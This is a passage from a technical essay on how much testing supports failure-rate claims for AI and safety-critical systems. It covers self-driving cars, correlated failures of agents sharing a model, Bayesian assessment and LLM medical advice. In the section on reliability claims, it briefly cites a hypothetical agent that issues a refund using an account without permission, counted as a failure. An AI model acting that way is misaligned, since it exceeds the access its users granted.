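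Newer models did better in a study of real patients. In *The Influence of Patient Persona and Affective Framing on Management Recommendations*, Narayan, Mariajoseph and colleagues (2026) used the cases of 67 people with an unruptured brain aneurysm (a weak bulge in an artery). A hospital team had already recommended treatment or observation for each patient. The researchers described each case to GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro in four ways: as a clinician would, in the patient's voice, in the patient's voice with an added fear of treatment, and in the patient's voice with an added fear of going untreated. They ran each version five times and used the majority answer.

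Between 78 and 97 per cent of definite recommendations, including the type of operation, stayed the same across versions of the case description. That range excludes cases in which a model stopped giving a definite answer. When the patient feared treatment, Claude switched from recommending it to giving no definite answer in ten cases. Gemini stopped recommending treatment in seven cases when only the narration changed to the patient's voice.

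Across the models, adding fear moved 10 recommendations to the hospital team's choice and 18 away from it. Narayan and colleagues conclude that anxiety moves the advice away from the experts' choice, but chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven nearly one time in five. A change in advice may also be appropriate, because a patient's fear of surgery is a legitimate consideration when the medical arguments are finely balanced.

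A model's advice can be consistent and still unsafe. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, some answers about lung disease contained relevant medical information but left out an essential warning sign.

Both comparisons of wording also relied on majority votes, which hide some of the variation between runs. If a model recommends treatment on 70 per cent of runs, the majority of five runs will recommend it 84 per cent of the time. A patient who asks once has a 30 per cent chance of not being recommended treatment, compared with 16 per cent under the majority vote.

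## How much testing a failure-rate claim needs

If an agent fails a task 30 per cent of the time, five runs will usually include at least one failure. A system that fails once in 100,000 demands would probably get through 5,000 without failing, and safety engineers often ask for even lower failure rates. Calculating how long a test must be to support a given failure rate is simple, but the results are discouraging.

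### The parts of a reliability claim

Pan and colleagues require any reliability claim to have a definition of failure, an operating envelope and evidence, which they call the reliability triangle. Earlier, *Statistical Perspectives on Reliability of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2021) named failure, time and environment as the key elements.

For the pedestrian braking system, a full claim might read: "In the light, weather and traffic that family cars meet, at up to 80 km/h, this version fails to stop the car before it hits a person in the lane in fewer than 1 in 1,000 encounters. We staged 4,603 encounters without a failure, which supports this at 99 per cent confidence." Under a vaguer definition of failure, a car that slowed from 50 to 10 km/h before hitting somebody might count as a success. For agents, Pan and colleagues also count unacceptable conduct as failure, so an agent that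 issues the right refund but uses an account without permission has failed.

### Targets in safety engineering

The most quoted target comes from civil aviation, which allows fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failure conditions per flight hour. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) takes it from a US Federal Aviation Administration circular and notes that it leaves out software faults. Over a fleet of 1,000 aircraft with working lives of 30 years, even this rate gives a probability of about 0.1 that at least one such failure will occur, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

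IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems, sets four safety integrity levels. It defines them by failures per demand for systems that rarely have to act, such as an emergency shutdown system, and by dangerous failures per hour for those that act often or continuously. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) reproduces the bands below. The amounts of testing come from *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015).

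| Level | Failure probability per demand | Failure-free demands needed | Dangerous failures per hour | Failure-free hours needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 46 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 460,000 |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 460 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 4.6 million |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 4,600 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 46 million |
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 46,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 460 million |

These amounts of testing give 99 per cent confidence that the system's failure rate is below the upper limit of its band. An annex to the standard specifies ten times as much testing because its figures are based on the lower limit.

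### The failure-free testing formula

Suppose a system fails on each demand with probability p, independently of the others. It gets through one demand with probability 1 − p and through n demands in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. A tester who wants confidence C that the failure probability is below p makes n large enough that a system exactly at p would pass with a probability of only 1 − C. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 1 − C and taking logarithms gives

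n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p).

For p = 10⁻³ and C = 0.99, this is −4.605 / −0.0010005, or 4,603 demands. When p is small, n is close to 4.6/p for 99 per cent confidence and 3/p for 95 per cent, so a target ten times stricter needs ten times the testing.

The 99 per cent means that at most one in 100 systems with a failure rate exactly at the limit would pass the test. It is not the probability that this system is good enough.

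Good systems also often fail this test. A system that is twice as reliable as required, failing once in 2,000 demands, has only a one in ten chance of completing 4,603 demands without a failure. To have a 90 per cent chance of passing, a system's failure rate has to be more than 40 times lower than the limit. A tester who decides beforehand to tolerate one failure needs about 6,600 demands instead.

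### Hundreds of millions of miles

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), a RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock applied the formula to self-driving cars. Road crashes in the United States killed 32,719 people in 2013, or 1.09 for every 100 million miles driven. A fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that its death rate is no higher. A hundred cars averaging 25 miles an hour, day and night, would take 12.5 years to drive that far.

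The 1.09 figure counts deaths, which are not independent events because one crash can kill several people. The blog Driverless Future repeated the calculation with fatal crashes and got 291 million miles, which changes the result little.

A real fleet will have fatal crashes, which increases the distance it must drive to support a claim about its failure rate. Estimating a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles to within 20 per cent takes about 8.8 billion miles. If the cars are 20 per cent safer than human drivers, the fleet has to drive about 11 billion miles to have an 80 per cent chance of showing, at 95 per cent confidence, that they are safer at all. That would take the hundred cars some 500 years. If the cars are only 5 per cent safer, the fleet has to drive 215 billion miles. The human rate also changes over time, and was 1.73 in 1994.

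Injuries are a more practical measure because they are more common. Driving 3.9 million miles without a reported injury is enough to support a claim that the rate is at most 77 per 100 million miles. But a low injury rate doesn't establish a low death rate, because fatal crashes may have different causes.

### A million years of testing

Butler and Finelli, of NASA's Langley Research Center, did a similar calculation for aircraft in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They considered a system whose probability of failure during a ten-hour mission must not exceed 10⁻⁹. Its mean time to failure has to be about 10¹⁰ hours, so testing one unit would take 1.14 million years on average to produce a failure. With 10,000 units tested at once, it would take 114 years.

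Even that understates the testing needed, because a failure-free run as long as the mean time to failure gives only 63 per cent confidence, and 95 per cent would take three times as long. Products sold in large numbers accumulate hours much faster, but only after the public has begun to depend on them.

### Extrapolating from repairs

A program becomes more reliable as developers fix the faults they find. Reliability growth models fit a curve to this improvement and use it to predict the failure rate after the latest repair. This might seem to make most of the testing unnecessary.

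Butler and Finelli tried this on data from an earlier experiment. One program failed on 98 per cent of inputs after the first repair and on 0.077 per cent after the sixth. On the fitted line, each repair divides the failure probability by about four. To meet the target, a system that processes ten inputs a second for ten hours needs a failure probability of 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input, which the line reaches after 23 repairs. But the 23rd fault would cause a failure on only about one input in 10¹⁴, and finding it would take some 340,000 years. The prediction also relies on the line staying straight for more than eleven orders of magnitude beyond the data.

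Testing brings diminishing returns, according to Littlewood and Strigini, because faults that cause frequent failures show up early. The remaining faults cause failures less often, so removing them improves reliability less. In data from large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and the only way to rule that out by testing is another long run without failures.

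The danger of a bad repair seems greater for a learned model than for conventional code, where an engineer can often confine a change to one module. Retraining the pedestrian detector on photographs of people lying in the road changes weights that it also uses to detect people standing up, so the new model may miss some people the old one detected, even if it detects others the old one missed.

### Multiplying the reliabilities of redundant parts

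Engineers get very reliable hardware from ordinary parts by using several and taking a majority vote. If three separately written programs each fail on one input in a million, and do so independently, the chance that at least two fail on the same input is about 3 × (10⁻⁶)², or 3 × 10⁻¹². At one input a second, the voted system's probability of failure is about 10⁻⁸ per hour. Each program needs only a feasible amount of testing, because the system's failure rate is calculated from the individual rates.

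The hourly figure depends on the three programs failing independently. If they always failed together, it would be 0.0036, over 300,000 times worse. Independence is also hard to test for. Butler and Finelli imagine programs that each fail once in 100,000 hours but fail together once in ten million. If the programs were independent, they would fail together around once in several billion hours. A hundred years of testing would most likely show no joint failure, and the tester would wrongly conclude that the programs were independent.

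In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 versions of a program written from the same requirements and ran each on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. One reason is that programmers make similar mistakes. Littlewood and Strigini add that some inputs are harder than others for every program, so one program's failure is evidence that the input is hard and that the others are more likely to fail on it. Heavy fog, for example, would make two pedestrian detectors both more likely to fail, even if different companies had trained them on different photographs.

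Redundancy can still help. Daniels and Tudor cite a later analysis of the same data, in which a vote of three versions was five to nine times more reliable than a typical single version. This gain is worthwhile but much smaller than it would be if the versions failed independently.

### Agents that share a model

Developers now often have one AI agent check another's work, and both may run on the same model. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) measured how often such pairs fail together. In 18,000 trials, one agent handed its work to a second, and a fixed program scored both. When both ran on the same small Mistral model, they failed together on 36.3 per cent of tasks, compared with the 14.6 per cent expected if their failures were independent. Both agents failed on nine in ten of the tasks where at least one did.

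Replacing one agent's model weakened the link between the two agents' failures. Choosing the replacement from a different company did not reliably weaken it further. With models from different companies, both agents still failed 79 per cent of the tasks that at least one failed.

Part of this overlap probably comes from the handoff, since a bad result from the first agent makes the second agent's task harder. But Bhardwaj and colleagues also tested groups in which two of three workers had to succeed, and same-model pairs still overlapped on about 83 to 85 per cent. The small model failed on more than a third of tasks, so the exact figures may not carry over to better models. When the stronger Grok 4.5 was the first agent, it failed on only 33 of 1,901 tasks. The second agent failed on all 33, whereas about two would be expected if failures were independent.

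*More Agents, More Reliable?* (Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2026) tested a vote among three different models, each of which read official web pages and listed the hazard warnings for a chemical. The best model, GPT-5-mini, made no errors in 90 runs, the vote made one, and the two weaker models erred on 7 and 30 runs. The vote therefore protected against choosing a bad model but did not beat the best one.

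The voter, which combines the agents' answers, can also fail, and adding agents can't reduce the system's failure probability below the voter's. Tunctürk and colleagues calculate that if the voter failed on 5 per cent of demands, the vote would lose most of its advantage over even the middle model.

### Other evidence, and the view twenty years later

Littlewood and Strigini reached much the same conclusion as Butler and Finelli in the same year. For an observer with no prior opinion, a system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of running another 1,000. By the same reasoning, the observer would need to see a billion failure-free hours before giving the system an even chance of running another billion.

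They also asked whether other evidence could fill the gap. Suppose a development method has produced ten systems and all ten met their target. If we again start with no opinion, the probability that the next system will meet its target is 11/12, so there is about an 8 per cent chance that it won't. A mathematical proof applies to a formal description of the system and its surroundings, and that description may be wrong. Combining several kinds of evidence helps, but they judged that it would not provide the improvement of several orders of magnitude required.

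They advised designing the rest of the system so that it doesn't need such reliable software. Guidelines for the British nuclear industry, for example, assumed that safety-critical software fails at least once in every 10,000 demands on average, whatever its makers claim, so plants also need separate protection. A tester can check a claimed failure rate of one in 10,000 with 46,000 demands.

Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, still thought their earlier message valid, and found that some requirements had become stricter without matching progress in checking them. The protection system of the Sizewell B nuclear plant had needed a failure probability of 10⁻⁷ per demand, while a newer British reactor design called for 10⁻⁹. They said they had never set a fixed ceiling such as 10⁻⁴, because the limit depends on the system and on how much evidence it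 is practical to collect. They would also now put more weight on how confident anyone can be in a claim.

Cheaper computers had made very long simulated tests possible by then. With such tests, the doubt shifts to the simulator and the test oracle, the program or person that decides whether each output was right. If the oracle misses a random tenth of failures, the tester can compensate by running 11 per cent more demands. But testing provides no evidence about a kind of failure the oracle never recognises, however long the test runs. Likewise, if the simulator never generates a person lying in the road, the test can't show whether a pedestrian detector would miss one.

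### Where the assumptions give way

The formula holds only if demands are independent, the failure probability is constant, the system doesn't change, and the test conditions match the conditions of use. Ladkin and Littlewood add that testers must detect every failure.

Daniels and Tudor think most software breaks these rules. If a program that mishandles 29 February had been started on 1 March 2016, it would have run for 35,040 hours without failing, then failed the next day. They object to treating software like hardware that wears out, because a program is either right or wrong for a given input. Ladkin and Littlewood answer that nobody knows when a failing input will arrive, so failures in use are still uncertain events. That seems right. The leap-year program mainly shows that the test didn't sample the dates on which people would use it, though it is still a good reason to distrust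 a long record without failures.

**Independent demands.** A plain image classifier meets this requirement fairly well, because its output depends only on the current image, whereas much ordinary software carries information over from earlier inputs. But people can overcount demands by treating 30 frames of the same pedestrian as 30 independent ones. Tunctürk and colleagues made 267 usable calls to their models but used only nine chemicals, so they estimate that the evidence is worth between 9 and 267 independent demands. Agents with a memory meet the requirement less well, since one bad entry can spoil many later tasks. Driving failures may also cluster. Pan and colleagues found that, for two of four companies, monthly counts of test cars leaving autonomous mode varied two to three times as much as independent events would.

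**A constant failure probability.** Seasons and users' habits change, so a failure rate measured in June may not hold in November even if the network stays the same.

**An unchanged system.** This is probably the hardest assumption for learned systems to meet. Daniels and Tudor point out that testing must start again after any change unless someone can justify keeping the old data. A company that updates its driving software every month would need about 15,000 cars running day and night to cover 275 million miles between updates. The developer of an AI agent may not know when a provider has changed the underlying model.

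**Matching conditions.** Ladkin and Littlewood insist that the mix of inputs in the test be identical to the mix in use. In the earlier example, the braking system failed on 1 in 10,000 daytime demands, but on 1 in 280 of all the demands a night delivery van meets. The system would get through 4,603 daytime demands without a failure about 63 per cent of the time. Its maker could then report a failure probability below 1 in 1,000 at 99 per cent confidence, even though the system's failure probability in the van was more than three times that limit. With conventional software, engineers can sometimes argue from the code that darkness makes no difference, but nobody can make that argument from a network's weights.

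Testing may not detect every failure. If a car's detector misses a person who then steps back onto the pavement, the car drives on and the log doesn't record the miss. An agent's wrong answer can also go unnoticed if it is plausible enough.

Real systems seldom meet all these conditions. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 message to a system safety mailing list, concedes this but still finds the calculation useful for exposing claims that would fail even if every condition held. For instance, ten million miles without a death show only that the rate is below 30 deaths per 100 million miles, at 95 per cent confidence. That limit is more than 27 times the human rate, so a company with only that record can't claim to have matched human drivers.

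## Adding prior knowledge and field records to a failure-rate claim

The formula for failure-free testing uses only the test results. By the time a car reaches public roads, its makers have also run simulations, checked its backup systems and perhaps operated earlier versions. Bayesian inference is the standard way to combine such evidence with test results.

An assessor starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible failure rate before the test. Suppose the assessor gives an 80 per cent chance that a braking system fails on one demand in 1,000 and a 20 per cent chance that it fails on one in 100. The system would have a 90 per cent chance of getting through 100 demands without a failure at the lower rate, and a 37 per cent chance at the higher rate. If the test shows no failures, the probability that the system has the lower rate rises to 0.8 × 0.90 / (0.8 × 0.90 + 0.2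 × 0.37), or 91 per cent. Unlike a classical confidence level, this is a probability about the particular system under test.

### Why a complete prior is hard to defend

A complete prior is a curve over all possible failure rates. Assessors rarely have evidence for the whole curve, and usually pick one that is mathematically convenient. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, warn that this adds unjustified assumptions. The choice of curve can determine the result when the data contain few or no failures, though it hardly matters when they contain many.

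The choice of prior changes how much evidence a claim needs. Suppose the claim is that a self-driving car causes no more deaths per mile than human drivers, at 95 per cent confidence. A uniform prior, which treats all rates as equally likely, requires 275 million miles without a death, practically the same as the classical test. The Jeffreys prior, another common choice, requires about 176 million. Neither prior describes what anyone believes about cars. The uniform prior, for example, implies a 99 per cent chance that the car causes more than one death every 100 miles.

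### The least favourable prior

Conservative Bayesian inference, which Peter Bishop and colleagues introduced in 2011, requires much less from the assessor. The assessor might say only "I am 80 per cent confident that the failure rate is below 10⁻³". Infinitely many priors fit that statement, and the method uses the one that gives the lowest confidence in the claim after the test.

The original method covered only tests without failures. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, extended it to records with some failures. Their theorem uses these quantities:

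- ε is the engineering goal, the failure rate the developers aimed for, and θ is the assessor's confidence before the test that the system meets it.
- A floor, such as 10⁻¹⁵, is the lowest rate the assessor considers possible, since a tyre can burst even if the software is perfect.
- p is the rate the assessor wants to claim, which must be higher than ε.
- L(x) = xᵏ(1 − x)ⁿ⁻ᵏ is the likelihood of k failures in n demands if the true rate is x.

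The least favourable prior puts all its probability on just two rates. It gives probability θ to a rate x₁ that meets the goal, chosen to make the observed record as unlikely as possible. It gives the remaining 1 − θ to a rate x₃ that is too high for the claim, chosen to make the record as likely as possible. The assessor's confidence in the claim is then at least

θL(x₁) / (θL(x₁) + (1 − θ)L(x₃)).

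If the test produces no failures, x₁ is the goal itself and x₃ is only just above p. The number of failure-free demands needed for confidence C is

n = ln[C(1 − θ) / ((1 − C)θ)] / ln[(1 − ε)/(1 − p)].

If an assessor is 80 per cent confident before testing that a system meets a goal of 10⁻³, claiming a failure rate below 10⁻² at 95 per cent confidence takes 173 failure-free demands, compared with 299 for the classical test. Claiming a rate below 2 × 10⁻³ takes 1,556, slightly more than the classical 1,497, because a system that just meets the goal is hard to distinguish from one that just misses the claim. No amount of testing supports a claim below 10⁻³, because the assessor has given no reason to believe the rate is lower than the goal.

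### 69 million miles or 476 million

Zhao and colleagues applied the theorem to the death rate that Kalra and Paddock used, 1.09 per 100 million miles. They supposed that a company aims for a car 100 times safer than human drivers and wants to claim, at 95 per cent confidence, that the car is at least as safe as a human driver.

| Confidence in the goal before road testing | Miles without a death |
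|---|---|
| 90 per cent | 69 million |
| 50 per cent | 273 million |
| 10 per cent | 476 million |
| Classical test, no prior | 275 million |

An assessor who starts at 95 per cent needs no road testing, so most of the saving comes from the starting belief, which needs its own evidence. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this evidence could come from a separate safety system that stops the car and is simple enough to verify by conventional methods. The assessor could also look at how many similar systems, verified in a similar way, later turned out to be safe. This seems a reasonable basis for some confidence, but 90 per cent confidence in a hundredfold improvement is a lot to have before a car has driven on public roads. Zhao and colleagues don't insist that anyone could justify that much confidence for so strict a goal.

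A single death raises the classical requirement from 275 million miles to about 435 million, and the conservative one from 69 million to nearly 1.6 billion. Under the least favourable prior, a car that meets the goal now has a death rate at the floor, 10⁻¹⁵ per mile, so one death is strong evidence that the car does not meet the goal. If the assessor raises the floor to 10⁻¹², the conservative requirement falls to about 0.9 billion miles, though no road data could distinguish between the two floors.

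### When a clean record lowers confidence

These calculations assume that each demand or mile is independent of the last. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, let the assessor doubt this by adding a second unknown, the probability that a failure is followed by another. If this probability is higher than the ordinary failure rate, failures come in clusters.

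In one of their examples, an assessor is 75 per cent confident that a system fails at most once in 100,000 demands and wants to claim that it fails less than once in 10,000. The table below gives the results for an assessor who is certain that the tests are independent and for one who sees a 1 per cent chance that failures cluster.

| Failure-free demands | Confidence, certain of independence | Confidence, 1 per cent doubt |
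|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 75% |
| 10,000 | 88% | 87% |
| 50,000 | 99.6% | 97.5% |
| 500,000 | over 99.9% | 34% |
| 1,000,000 | over 99.9% | 0.3% |

The fall in the last column comes from one extreme possibility, that the system fails either every demand in the test or none of them. If such a system had a one in 10,000 chance of failing them all, it would almost certainly show no failures however long the test ran. A system that only just meets the goal, failing independently once in 100,000 demands, would get through a million without failing only about once in 22,000 attempts. A very long clean record therefore fits the all-or-nothing system much better. A real test has much the same effect if it never includes the difficult inputs or if its test oracle misses errors.

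A few failures among many successes rule out the all-or-nothing explanation. Further successes then count increasingly in the system's favour, and confidence can approach certainty, but this takes far more testing, particularly if some of the failures were consecutive. An assessor who began with a strong belief in clustering may never become that confident.

Confidence also doesn't collapse if the system might be perfect, as a very simple reactor shutdown system might be. An assessor who is 70 per cent confident of perfection and has the same 1 per cent doubt ends up 98.6 per cent confident, and testing alone can't raise that figure. A pedestrian detector isn't plausibly perfect, so its developers would do better to rule out faults in the test directly, for instance by planting known failures and checking that the log records them.

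### Logs that leave out the type of failure

A log may record that a system failed without recording how. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, examine this problem for a safety monitor that checks each move a self-driving car plans and allows it or intervenes, for example by braking. The monitor can fail by intervening when a move is safe (a false alarm) or by allowing a dangerous one (a miss).

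Their invented log includes both false alarms and misses. The monitor intervenes unnecessarily at 14.8 metres per second, with an object 22.4 metres ahead and the gap closing at 7.3 metres per second. Two decisions later, with the gap at 20.9 metres, it allows a move it should have stopped. If the monitor brakes and nothing happens, that doesn't show that braking was necessary, so someone has to reconstruct what would have happened without braking, usually by simulation. In 50,000 decisions under one set of conditions, the example has 49,996 correct decisions, two false alarms and two misses, which a coarser log would record only as four failures.

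Salako and Muhammad gave assessors the same 90 per cent confidence in a failure rate of about 10⁻¹⁰ and compared what each would conclude. Without failures, the type of log made no difference. They then supposed that the monitor fails once after about 9 × 10¹¹ correct decisions, and calculated how many more correct decisions would restore the lost confidence:

- With a log that omits the type, about 10¹⁰.
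- With the type recorded and a floor of 10⁻¹⁵ for each type, about 10¹³.
- With the type recorded and a floor only for the two types combined, no number is enough.

The coarse log gives the most optimistic answer even though the assessor used the least favourable prior each time, so the method is conservative only relative to the evidence the assessor puts into it. A good monitor might fail once in ten billion decisions, and almost all its failures might be false alarms. A miss is then strong evidence that the monitor isn't a good one, whereas a failure of unspecified type is not.

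When nobody can determine which type each failure was, Salako and Muhammad advise calculating the result for every possible split and using the worst. For two failures, the possible splits are two false alarms, one false alarm and one miss, or two misses. The sizes of these differences depend on floors that are hard to establish, and the reliability targets are only illustrative. But recording the type when a failure happens takes little effort, and engineers need that information anyway because a missed pedestrian and an unnecessary stop require different repairs.

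### 479 disengagements

Field records also need a measure of exposure, such as distance driven. Pan and colleagues analysed 479 disengagements (occasions when a test car left autonomous mode) that four companies reported in California between December 2017 and November 2019. They fitted a trend to each company's monthly rate of disengagements per mile.

| Company | Disengagements | Per 1,000 miles | Monthly trend | Standard error |
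|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 224 | 0.083 | −0.021 | 0.016 |
| Cruise | 154 | 0.120 | −0.072 | 0.012 |
| Pony AI | 43 | 0.225 | −0.146 | 0.042 |
| Zoox | 58 | 0.593 | +0.008 | 0.023 |

Waymo had the lowest rate per mile of the four, although it looks worst by raw counts and Pony AI looks best. Waymo had driven about 2.7 million miles, and Pony AI fewer than 200,000.

A trend of −0.021 means that Waymo's rate fell by about 2 per cent a month, or nearly 40 per cent over two years. If disengagements were independent events, the standard error would be 0.011 and the trend would be 1.9 standard errors below zero, at the edge of what statisticians usually accept as a real change. But allowing for the extra variation in Waymo's monthly counts raises the standard error to 0.016, which puts the trend only 1.3 standard errors below zero, a result chance could easily produce. Pan and colleagues conclude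 that the right response was to keep monitoring rather than report progress. Cruise and Pony AI still show a clear improvement after the same correction.

A falling disengagement rate doesn't show that a car is becoming safer. The count often depends on a human driver noticing a problem and taking over, and a driver who has come to trust the car may do so less often. Zhao and colleagues say that treating the rate as a measure of safety is wrong and potentially dangerous, partly because it would give companies a reason to lower the rate without making the car safer.

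### What the driverless-taxi record can settle

Crashes are a better measure, and driverless cars have now covered enough miles to compare some kinds of crash with human driving. Waymo reports that its taxis had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It counts its crashes from mandatory federal reports, regardless of fault, and compares them with police records of human drivers' crashes on similar streets in the same five urban areas. The crash counts below are calculated from the differences Waymo published.

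| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected for human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | about 183 | about 1,024 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | about 80 | about 437 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | about 3 | about 58 | 95% fewer |

The difference for injuries of any kind is too large to be chance, and probably too large to come from the choice of comparison. Waymo raises the injury-crash rate for human drivers to allow for the 32 per cent of injury crashes that people don't report to the police, but without that adjustment its taxis would still have about 74 per cent fewer injury crashes. Empty taxis could also account for some of the difference, because they have nobody inside to injure. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, finds from regulators' data that nearly half the taxis' miles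 in California carry no passenger. But empty miles can't explain much of the lower rate of airbag deployments, which depend mainly on the force of the crash.

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, provides independent support from an earlier period, 2021 to 2024. Companies had to report even trivial contacts, so the researchers read the descriptions of 736 incidents and judged which ones a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Only 22 per cent qualified. On that basis, Waymo's driverless cars had 68 per cent fewer crashes per mile than human drivers. The researchers couldn't calculate rates for other companies because only Waymo published its mileage in enough detail.

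For serious injuries, the small number of crashes leaves more uncertainty. With three crashes where human drivers would have had 58, the true reduction could plausibly be from about 85 to 99 per cent. That is strong evidence of a large improvement for the five areas combined, but not for each one. Waymo lists a 100 per cent reduction in the Atlanta area, but human drivers would have had about two serious crashes over the same distance, so a fleet no safer than they are would have none about 15 per cent of the time.

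Only the fatality rate remains unsettled. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* notes that the company doesn't yet have enough miles to analyse fatal crashes separately. With no deaths, 271 million miles would almost meet the 275 million that the classical test requires. But *Data*, an article on the Tucson.com news site, describes a crash in September 2025 in which a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo taxi, fell, and died after another car hit them. Waymo may not have been to blame, but its comparisons count crashes regardless of blame. Even if this were the only death on record, the data would be compatible with a rate of up to 1.75 deaths per 100 million miles, well above the human figure of 1.09. The human figure is also a poor comparison, because it covers all American roads in 2013, including the motorways that Waymo's data leave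 out.

These figures may not carry over to other conditions. Auto.cz's *Waymo hlásí o 82 % méně nehod se zraněním* reports Waymo's own cautions that it hardly ever snows in these areas and that the comparison doesn't match for time of day. The miles also go back to 2019, and Waymo has repeatedly updated its software since, so the figures describe the company's operation over those years better than the version on the road today.

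### Old evidence after a model update

Zhao and colleagues offer a way to keep some of the old evidence after an update, by asking how confident the assessor is that the new version is no worse than the old one. In their example, the old version has driven the 69 million miles without a death that support the claim at 90 per cent prior confidence. How many more miles the new version needs depends on the answer:

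- An assessor who is certain that it is no worse needs no new miles.
- At 99 per cent confidence, the new version must drive about 19 million miles without a death.
- At 80 per cent, it must drive about 170 million.

The last figure is more than twice what the old version needed. The case for the old version started with 90 per cent confidence that it met a very strict goal, whereas the case for the new one rests only on 80 per cent confidence that it is no worse than the old one.

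A longer record for the old version can even increase the number of miles the new version must drive. The least favourable prior includes a scenario in which the old version was almost perfect and the new one isn't good enough. The more miles the old version drove without a death, the better this scenario fits. At 80 per cent confidence, extra old miles at first reduce the number of new miles required, but eventually increase it.

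The same calculation applies when an unchanged car moves to a new city. Confidence that the new roads are no more dangerous then replaces confidence in the update. Retraining has side effects, so 99 per cent confidence in an update to a learned model seems hard to justify. Replaying recorded encounters through the old and new versions would help, but only for the situations recorded. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) treat change over time as a separate part of the safety argument for systems with learned components, with its own claims to justify.

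### Releasing a system in stages

Staged deployment limits the harm from a mistaken prior. The developer releases a few cars, waits for them to build up a record, and adds more only if that record remains free of failures. Salako and Muhammad describe a version by Bishop and colleagues called confidence bootstrapping, which uses conservative Bayesian inference to bound the chance of getting through a limited future period without a failure. This is much easier than establishing whether the failure rate will stay below 10⁻⁸ indefinitely.

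Suppose an assessor is 90 per cent confident that failures are too rare to matter over the whole trial, and knows nothing about the other 10 per cent of cases. Before any driving, the guaranteed chance of a failure-free first stage is only 90 per cent. After a clean first stage, the least favourable prior gives these chances for the second:

| Length of the second stage compared with the first | Chance of no failure, at least |
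|---|---|
| One tenth | 99.6% |
| The same | 97.4% |
| Ten times | 92.7% |

Expanding slowly therefore keeps the risk at each step low while building the record that supports the next step. The first stage is the most uncertain, so it should be small enough, and perhaps slow enough or closely enough supervised, that a failure would do little harm. The figures in the table hold only if the operational profile stays the same from stage to stage and the assessor has good reason to believe that any software update between stages makes the system no worse.

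## When insensitivity to input changes is evidence of reliability

Even a staged release begins by exposing people to a system with almost no track record. Manufacturers want evidence of a low failure rate before that happens, and robustness tests are among the cheapest they can run. A good result can support a claim about reliability only if several other conditions hold.

### Adding up local failure probabilities

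Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers*, turn robustness results into a failure rate by simple arithmetic. They divide the possible inputs into small cells and estimate the probability that the model errs on a random input from each cell. They multiply each of these local failure probabilities, p, by the chance w that the next input in use falls in that cell, and add up the results:

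failure probability = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₘpₘ.

The weights come from the operational profile. Bensalem and colleagues point out that an error rate weighted this way is the same quantity as the failure probability per demand in IEC 61508.

Suppose a pedestrian detector has only three cells:

| Cell | Share of demands | Local failure probability | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 0.90 | 10⁻⁵ | 0.9 × 10⁻⁵ |
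| Dry night | 0.09 | 10⁻⁴ | 0.9 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Fog at dusk | 0.01 | 10⁻² | 10 × 10⁻⁵ |
| All | 1 | | 11.8 × 10⁻⁵ |

The total failure rate is 1.18 × 10⁻⁴, or about one failure in 8,500 demands. Fog at dusk accounts for one demand in 100 but 85 per cent of the failures. Halving the detector's failure rate on clear days would lower the total by 4 per cent, while halving it in fog at dusk would lower the total by 42 per cent. An unweighted average of the three local figures would be nearly 30 times too high.

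The weighted sum of the local figures follows from the rules of probability. If the local figures count wrong answers and the weights are right, lower sensitivity to noise means a lower failure rate. The local figures are also easy to obtain, because testers can make millions of noisy copies of an input without labelling each one.

Each cell must be so small that every input in it has the same right answer, so Zhao and colleagues used 62,500 cells even for a toy problem with two input values. The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of input values, which makes checking every cell impossible for photographs. Instead, the researchers trained a network to compress each image to 8 or 16 numbers, used those numbers to estimate how common that kind of image is, and tested noisy copies of the most common kinds. On MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits, weighting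 by how common each kind is lowered the estimated failure probability from 10.7 to 3.7 per cent. On the photographs of CIFAR-10, weighting made almost no difference (23.8 against 23.4 per cent). The weights describe how common an image is in the collection, which may be quite unlike how often a system in a post office or a car would encounter it.

### From a robustness score to a failure rate

Most robustness reports contain no cells or weights. They give a single score, such as "the answer stayed the same under 99 per cent of the tested changes", and leave the buyer to infer that the system will rarely fail. The score is then a proxy for the failure rate, and the inference needs five premises:

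1. The tested changes resemble those met in use.
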